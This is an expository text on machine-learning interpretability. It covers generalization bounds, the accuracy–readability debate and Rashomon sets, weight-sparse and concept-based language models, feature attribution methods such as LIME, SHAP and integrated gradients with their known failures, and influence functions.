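With 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, a 60-bit model has a margin of 0.047. Sixty bits are enough to describe a useful scorecard. Choosing eight variables out of 50 takes 29 bits, giving each a non-zero whole number of points from −5 to 5 takes another 27, and choosing one of 21 cut-offs brings the total to just under 60. For a 6,000-bit model, the margin is 0.46, so even if it made no errors on the 10,000 cases, the bound would only guarantee an error rate of at most 0.46 on new ones, barely better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. A long model may still predict well, as large networks do, but this bound can't be used to prove that it will.

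A model with a short description can still be unreadable. A 60-bit string could seed a random-number generator that sets the weights of a network with millions of connections. If that network had the same empirical risk as the scorecard, it would have the same guarantee, although nobody could follow its computation. An additive model with 46 curves, each stored as 32 steps of eight bits, takes 11,776 bits and has a margin of 0.64, yet a doctor could look through all 46 graphs. Description length measures how much a computer needs to store, but readability depends on variables with familiar meanings and a simple way of combining them. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A rule that lowers the risk score for asthma takes very few bits, but the bound no longer applies once the hospital changes how it treats those patients.

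### Whether readability costs accuracy

Breiman thought that modelers usually had to choose between accuracy and readability, and called this the Occam dilemma. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote in 2001. Hoadley disagreed, citing his credit-scoring work at Fair, Isaac. On one dataset, every model he fitted with between 27 and 36 variables performed equally well on the test sample, and added complexity did not help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

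Breiman's own Rashomon effect became the basis of a more general reply. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$ as all the models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one:

$$S(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat R(f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest empirical risk, and $\theta$ is the loss in fit that the modeller will accept. Semenova and colleagues reason that if the set is large, it may well contain a simple model.

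Semenova and colleagues illustrate their argument with a toy example of 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are nearly as good as the best. If 526 models are drawn at random and treated as the simple ones, the chance that none of them is in that 1 per cent is about half a per cent. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, and real modellers do not pick their simple models at random.

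Their main theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions about a complex class $\mathcal F_2$ and a simpler class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it. The loss must be bounded by some number $c$ and must change gradually, by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. Every model in the Rashomon set of $\mathcal F_2$ must also have a model from $\mathcal F_1$ within a distance $r$. Now place as many points as possible in the Rashomon set, all more than $2r$ apart, and call their number $B$. The balls of radius $r$ around these points do not overlap, and each contains a simple model. If the balls lie inside the Rashomon set, there are at least $B$ different simple models that fit nearly as well as the best complex one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalization gap of each is at most

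$$2K\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F_1)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity based on how well a class can fit random labels. The gap depends on the capacity of the simple class only.

The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then at least one simple model must fit almost as well as the best model. The size of the Rashomon set mainly affects how many such simple models there are. It doesn't settle whether short scorecards or small trees lie close to a given neural network, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

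They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public classification datasets. On each, they trained five types of classifier: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They estimated the size of the Rashomon set from 250,000 random decision trees, each seven questions deep, for each division of the data, with $\theta$ at 5 percentage points. Where the set made up a relatively large share of all such trees, the five methods had training results within about 5 per cent of one another, and training and test errors were similarly close. Even these shares were only of the order of $10^{-37}$ per cent. The results fit the theory, but a difference of 5 per cent could matter a great deal in medicine. Semenova and colleagues also warn that such trees may be a poor substitute for other models on image data.

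### Noise and the size of the Rashomon set

Rudin's 2025 essay gives a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in fields like medicine and criminal justice. She calls a problem noisy if the same input can have different outcomes, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models generalize worse. A modeller who notices the poor test results will switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. If simple functions can also approximate the complex ones, some of the good models will be readable. Rudin concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when outcomes are noisy.

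She had seen this in practice from 2007, when her team set out to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and data on electrical cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and redefine the problem. She says this made the final predictions more accurate.

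Breiman's hepatitis example seems to contradict this, since the outcome was noisy and his forest made fewer errors than logistic regression. Rudin responds to such comparisons that Breiman considered only linear models and CART trees as simple alternatives, and she expects additive models and optimized trees to close most of these gaps. That is plausible for many tabular datasets, but her general claim goes further than the theorem, because noise can make many models equally good without ensuring that any of them is readable.

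Equally good scorecards may use different variables, so a readable model does not settle which variables are important, a question that had puzzled Breiman. Rudin recommends measuring a variable's importance across many good models and many resampled versions of the data.

### The case against explaining black boxes

In 2019, Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. If a simple explanation matches a black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot easily tell which cases those are. If it matched in every case, it could replace the black box. An explanation might also match the black box's output while using different variables.

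Her best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues fitted a list of three rules to records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three at any age. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on those records, and a defendant could check it for mistakes.

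The argument is strong where such a replacement exists. It has less force against explanations that aren't meant to reproduce the model, such as a counterfactual that tells an applicant what income would have changed one decision. It also doesn't help with tasks that no readable model can do well. Rudin concedes that very large neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not a matter of chance.

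That explanation fits photographs better than it fits language models. Predicting the next token is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, since many different words can reasonably follow the same sentence, but no scorecard or small tree does it nearly as well as a transformer. The more likely reason is that her other condition fails, because no function short enough to fit on a sheet of paper approximates one that predicts text well.

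### Language models built to be read

Some researchers have tried to make the transformer itself more readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, concludes that linear and additive models were too limited for complex language tasks, but that sparse and modular networks may combine transparency with scale.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation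 mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts and connections, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with similar loss on the training text.

The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responded to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguished double marks from single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determined the closing mark. In another circuit, which counted nested brackets, an attention head averaged a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close one bracket instead of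 two. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

To match a dense model's ability, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build readable frontier models this way, and have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable. They did train one sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. In a promising but preliminary result, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark.

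Small circuits can also mislead. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding about circuit size. He then used the same search method to look for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. In other cases, a part of the network did different jobs in the extracted circuit and the full model. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which he suspects would have given larger but more faithful circuits.

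Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed their test if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else did not. On new text, rules passed for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training helped, but most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable rule, and even a reliable rule does not explain what a weight computes.

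The company Guide Labs has tried a cheaper approach at a larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts and trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to represent them. Just before the output, the model adds up the concepts' contributions and a remainder for whatever they do not cover, so the sum accounts exactly for the score of each possible token. Guide Labs reports that models trained with the concepts performed slightly worse than models trained without them, and that the gap did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. It also reports that the finished model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

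Steerling's last step resembles a scorecard, but it has 33,000 lines and a large neural network computes its inputs. *The Standard Interpretable Model* calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. It requires that each concept mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model, that the concepts completely determine the output, and that they combine in a way the user can work through. Steerling does not meet the second requirement, because its output also depends on the remainder, and a sum of thousands of terms is hard to work through, as the third requires. A reader can see how much a concept such as "legal language" contributed to a word, but the layers that computed how strongly the concept was present are as hard to read as those of any other transformer.

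## Attributing a prediction to its input features

When no readable model performs well enough, people usually turn to post-hoc explanations. Most of these score each input feature for its part in a prediction, and the common methods calculate the scores differently.

### Averages and local fits

Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot (2001) shows how a model's output changes, on average, with one input. To draw it for age in a model of hospital deaths, an analyst takes the records of $n$ patients, sets everybody's age to 40, leaves the other variables alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for other ages. For input $j$ and value $a$, the height of the plot is

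$$\mathrm{PD}_j(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(a,\,x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all of patient $i$'s inputs except input $j$.

If the model is a sum of one curve per variable, the plot for each variable reproduces its curve, shifted by a constant. In other models, the average can hide opposite effects. A drug that raises the predicted risk by 10 points in half the patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half has a flat plot. Setting everybody's age to 40 also creates patients who cannot exist, such as a 40-year-old who has smoked for 50 years, and the average includes the model's outputs for them.

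LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies $z_i$ of the input $x$, runs the model on each, and gives the copies closest to $x$ the largest weights $\pi_i$. It then fits a linear model to the outputs by minimizing

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(f(z_i)-b_0-b\cdot z_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

or a similar formula that keeps only a few coefficients. The coefficients $b$ are the explanation. For a photograph, the copies have some regions greyed out, and each coefficient belongs to a region.

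LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs, rather than to true labels, on perturbed copies of the input $x$. Using more copies reduces the sampling error but does not help to choose how far from $x$ they should lie. This distance can change whether the explanation shows the output rising or falling as $x$ increases. For example, if $f(x)=x^3-3x$ and the input is $x=0$, a line fitted very close to zero has a slope of about −3, while a line fitted with equal weights between −3 and 3 has a slope of 2.4.

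### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the inputs as players and the gap between this prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. Reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order, and record how much the expected output changes when input $j$ is revealed. The Shapley value of $j$ is the average of this change over all possible orders of the $d$ inputs:

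$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

Lundberg and Lee supported the use of Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. Among methods that write a prediction as a baseline plus one score per input, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the baseline and scores add up to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same.

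The theorem takes $v$ as given, but there are two common ways to calculate it. One can average over the cases that share the known values, which is the conditional version, or fill in the unknown inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones. Suppose that a model returns $x_1$, that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, and that both have a mean of 0. At $x_1=x_2=1$, the expected outputs are:

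| Inputs known | Conditional average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever input comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. In the independent version, $x_1$ always adds 1 and $x_2$ never adds anything, so their scores are 1 and 0.

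The conditional scores are better for measuring how much each value helps someone predict the model's output, since knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$. To find which inputs the model's formula uses, the independent scores are better. A lender who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's postcode needs the independent scores, because the conditional ones can be large for an input that the model ignores.

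Models that return $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average behave identically on real data, where the two inputs are always equal. The independent version can therefore distinguish these models only by running them on pairs such as $(1,-2)$, which never occur. If training never constrained the model's behaviour on such pairs, the scores partly reflect accidents of training. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise describes SHAP scores as depending on how the method fills in missing inputs whenever one input is calculated from another.

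### Sampling error in Shapley values

The exact formula requires $v$ for every subset of the inputs, or 1,048,576 subsets for 20 inputs. Software therefore estimates the scores from samples. In the simplest scheme, it repeatedly draws a random order of the inputs and a random case from the data. For each draw, it runs the model once with input $j$ still unknown and once with it revealed, filling in the unknown inputs from the random case. The estimate is the average difference between the two outputs over all draws.

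If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality for $m$ draws becomes

$$P\big(|\hat\phi_j-\phi_j|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,950 draws, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 73,800. Covering 20 inputs at once with a margin of 0.05 takes about 5,350 draws per input, by the union bound. These are worst-case figures, and practical algorithms often need fewer.

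The calculation assumes a fresh case for every draw. Many users instead fix a background sample of perhaps 100 cases, so the estimate converges to the Shapley value for those cases, which may differ from the population value. The conditional version is harder to estimate because few records, or none, share the exact values of several known inputs. In the example of the copied input, the scores of 0.5 and 1 for $x_1$ would still differ after any number of draws, because they estimate different quantities.

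### Gradients and integrated gradients

Backpropagation can calculate how fast a neural network's output changes with each input, $\partial f/\partial x_j$. These rates make up the gradient, which one can display as a heatmap when the input is an image. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. For example, the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ has a gradient of zero at $x=2$, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0.

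Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, addresses this by comparing the input with a baseline $b$, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

For $\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path to $x=2$ and 0 over the rest, so the score is $2\times0.5=1$. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property called completeness. But they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because $x_j-b_j=0$, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

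Attribution methods can disagree even on a simple function. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero for both. The gradient is 9 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives 3 and 6, which reverses the order. Shapley values with the same baseline are 4.5 each, since the function is zero when either input is zero. All these numbers are correct because each method measures something different. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, integrated gradients adds up each input's effect as both increase together from the baseline, and the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from the baseline.

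A single method can also produce inconsistent rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated data in which two correlated inputs had equal effects on the response, and found that SHAP's ranking of the two flipped about half the time. When their effects differed by 0.10, the ranking still flipped 48 per cent of the time with one version of the software and 34 per cent with another that is meant to reflect interventions on the inputs. The second version only approximates the conditional and causal definitions of SHAP, so the comparison tests that software more than those definitions.

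### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may care less about scores than about what would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 to answer with the closest input that gets a different decision:

$$\min_z\; d(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z)\ne f(x),$$

where $d$ measures distance.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus half of their debt is at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £33,000 and a debt of £10,000 reaches only £28,000, and would be approved if they earned £2,000 more or owed £4,000 less. The change in income is smaller in pounds, but the change in debt is smaller in standard deviations if these are £20,000 for income and £50,000 for debt. Either explanation would be true, but whoever chooses the distance measure decides which advice the applicant receives. A search for the smallest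 change may also return one that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, unless the developer rules it out.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

Bordt and colleagues regard each of these explanations as a statistic of a function. They say such a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. One way to argue for such a link, they say, is to show that different definitions converge. For example, Turing machines and two other definitions of a computable function turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that each had captured the same idea. Attribution methods have diverged instead, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that most of them lack a clear interpretation.

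The other way is to list the properties that any acceptable definition must have and prove that only one definition has them. SHAP's uniqueness theorem singles out one set of scores only for a given version of $v$. In the example of the copied input, one version gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, another gives 1 and 0, and each pair has all three properties for its own version. A user therefore cannot use the theorem to decide which pair means "important".

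This lack of clarity leads to misreadings. Bordt and colleagues list several from the literature, such as taking a score of zero to mean that an input is irrelevant, or a zero score on a protected variable to mean that a classifier is fair. They recommend measuring fairness directly, since good measures of it already exist. They also doubt that benchmarks can show what a score means, and point out that nobody would decide whether the mean or the median is better by scoring both on a collection of distributions.

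Some researchers hold that a model's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions, and should produce trust or general understanding. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial and these aims too broad for any single statistic. To address the same difficulty, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, built around choices such as the value function, the baseline and the distribution of altered inputs.

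### Explanations with a guarantee

Bordt and colleagues think more highly of anchors, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in 2018. An anchor is a condition on a few inputs that almost always leads to the same prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a general form of this idea. For a threshold $\tau$, a set of inputs $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction on $x$ if

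$$P_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big)\ge\tau.$$

In other words, among random cases that match $x$ on the inputs in $S$, at least a fraction $\tau$ receive the same prediction as $x$. This is easy to understand, but a useful explanation must also be short, and short sufficient reasons can be very hard to find.

Fixing another input can lower the probability that the model's output stays the same. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model outputs 1 except when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The case $(1,1)$ gives an output of 1. With nothing fixed, a random case gets the same output with probability 0.75. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 lowers the probability to 0.5, and fixing $x_2$ at 1 as well raises it to 1. A search that discards inputs one at a time can therefore stop too early. Bassan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a sufficient reason from which no input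 can be dropped is NP-hard, even for decision trees with independent inputs, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

They found that the problem becomes easier when the explanation covers the whole model. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs for which the same probability, averaged over all cases $x$, reaches $\tau$. Fixing another input never lowers this average. In the example, it rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with $x_1$ fixed. One can therefore start with all the inputs fixed and discard them one by one until removing any other would bring the average below $\tau$. For any model that runs efficiently, including a neural network, this takes a manageable time if $D$ consists of the cases in a fixed dataset. The resulting set may not be the smallest, and the guarantee covers only that dataset.

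Covering cases outside the dataset requires sampling, which raises the question of how many times to run the model. Koriche and Bounia (2026) study this question in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* for models with yes-or-no outputs and inputs that each take at most $c$ values. Their algorithm looks for the $k$ inputs that best determine the prediction. The error of a set of inputs is the chance that two random cases with the same values on those inputs receive different predictions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm returns a set whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

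The algorithm writes the model as a sum of simple terms, each involving some of the inputs, and the error of a set $K$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-W_K\big),$$

where $W_K$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve only inputs in $K$. It estimates the large coefficients by running the model on pairs of inputs that partly agree, drops inputs with little influence, and tries every set of up to $k$ of those that remain.

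The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to $c^{2k}/\varepsilon^4$. With 16 yes-or-no inputs, $k=3$, $\varepsilon=0.35$ and $\delta=0.1$, the published formula requires about 160 billion runs. Even that many runs give only a weak guarantee, because the error of the best set can never exceed 0.5. In experiments, Koriche and Bounia used 100 times fewer samples than the theory requires. On nine public datasets with 8 to 20 inputs, the algorithm still found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a simple method that adds one input at a time. But the simple method's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest, and it took a fraction of a second, whereas the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five on the datasets reported in detail.

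The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are independent. For a network trained on the COMPAS records, the best three inputs were whether the defendant was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Because the algorithm samples the two age inputs independently, some of the defendants it generates are both over 31 and under 25. As with SHAP, the result therefore depends partly on how the model behaves in cases that never occur.

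### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* why it is unsafe to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the object in the picture, as people often do. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output to the input. After each step they made new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it serves as a null model, and a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the weights are randomized.

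Randomising the network's weights in steps, starting from the top layers, changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which scales the activations of a late layer by their gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible after several steps, but the correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the bird's shape comes partly from the photograph itself.

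In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked like a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

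Defenders of the methods have questioned the test more than the principle behind it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so trained and random networks may both respond to it. They paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They tested only two methods and judged the maps by eye, but their result shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

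Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score on randomization tests, because its maps before and after randomization have nothing in common. Randomizing only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those layers ignore a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after. When Binder and colleagues instead replaced highlighted regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Blurring can produce images unlike any in the training data, so this comparison is not decisive either.

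Researchers still use the randomization test, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for a new image classifier. The replies suggest that the test can show when a map does not depend on the trained weights for a given task, but cannot rank methods by faithfulness.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can show how the output changes when one input moves a little from its present value. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the baseline. The methods must also be linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

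The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value $x_j$, and that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood extending a distance $\delta$ on either side of $x_j$. It also assumes that the class of models contains any model that behaves in a chosen way inside this neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption.

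Now take any two behaviours inside the neighbourhood, such as an output that rises with the input and one that falls. Consider any rule that guesses between them from the attribution alone. Let $p$ be its probability of recognizing the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it, and $q$ the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$p+q\le 1,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

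A feature's attribution score may not show how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose two models each take one input, with a present value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A returns $x$, while model B returns $3x$ up to $x=0.5$ and $2-x$ above that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value, so completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between these outputs, gives the input a score of 1 in each model. Yet raising the input slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. In general, one can produce any desired score by adjusting a model far from the present input, without changing its behaviour nearby.

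Since $p$ and $q$ describe the worst case, a rule might still work for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, chose 20 test cases, and moved single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range. They tried to predict from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, so the results may not hold for large ones.

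The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. They all give correct answers about linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. SHAP scores are still a valid way to divide the gap between a prediction and the average, if the user wants such a division and knows which version of $v$ produced it.

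For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so using a heatmap to choose a few pixels to test can still save work.

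Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials should admit. They interpreted values near zero as meaning that an admission rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of how well the treatment worked. But a rule can also have a Shapley value of zero because it raises the estimate in combination with some rules and lowers it in combination with others. A researcher can measure the effect of dropping one rule and keeping the rest by recalculating the estimate without that rule.

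## Attributing a prediction to its training examples

Heatmaps and Shapley values explain a fixed, trained model. Another kind of attribution measures how an output would have differed if one example had been missing from the training set. The direct test, leave-one-out retraining, is to delete the example and retrain the model from scratch. The resulting change in the output is the example's influence. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation, so researchers try to estimate influence from the one model they already have.

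### The influence function

The estimate comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can distort a result. Frank Hampel described the influence function in 1974, and from 1977 Dennis Cook used similar calculations to find the observations that most affect a regression. Later researchers mostly worked with tiny datasets until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks.

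Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters with the lowest empirical risk $\hat R$. Instead of deleting $z$ outright, give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new best parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $\hat R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla\hat R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

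For small $\epsilon$, the first term is approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the empirical risk, which describes how sharply the risk curves upwards in each direction around $\hat\theta$. Solving for the change in the parameters gives $\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Deleting $z$ from $n$ examples means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss converts the change in the parameters into a change in that loss:

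$$\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters move when $z$ is removed from the training data. The inverse Hessian makes the movement larger in directions where the loss on the other examples has little curvature. A positive result means that deleting $z$ would make the test prediction worse.

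An average is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose ten values have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. The mean minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, whose second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the value 14 is $-(14-5)=-9$. The formula predicts that dropping this value changes the mean by $-9/10=-0.9$. The other nine values add up to 36, so the mean actually falls to 4, a change of −1.0. The estimate is too small because $H$ still includes the deleted value. With 1,000 values, the error would be only 0.1 per cent.

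### From hospital records to language models

The Hessian of the pneumonia network would have about 48 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using a procedure that multiplies the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Repeating this procedure gives an approximation to $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$. They calculated this approximation once per test case, then combined it with the gradient of each training example.

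For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. But in that test they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

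Koh and Liang also used the method to trace a fault they had planted in a model that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data had included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who were not, leaving four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. They could not identify the cause from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 variables had larger coefficients than the variable for being a child. But when they calculated influences for one misclassified child, the four training children each scored 30 to 40 times higher than the next most influential patient.

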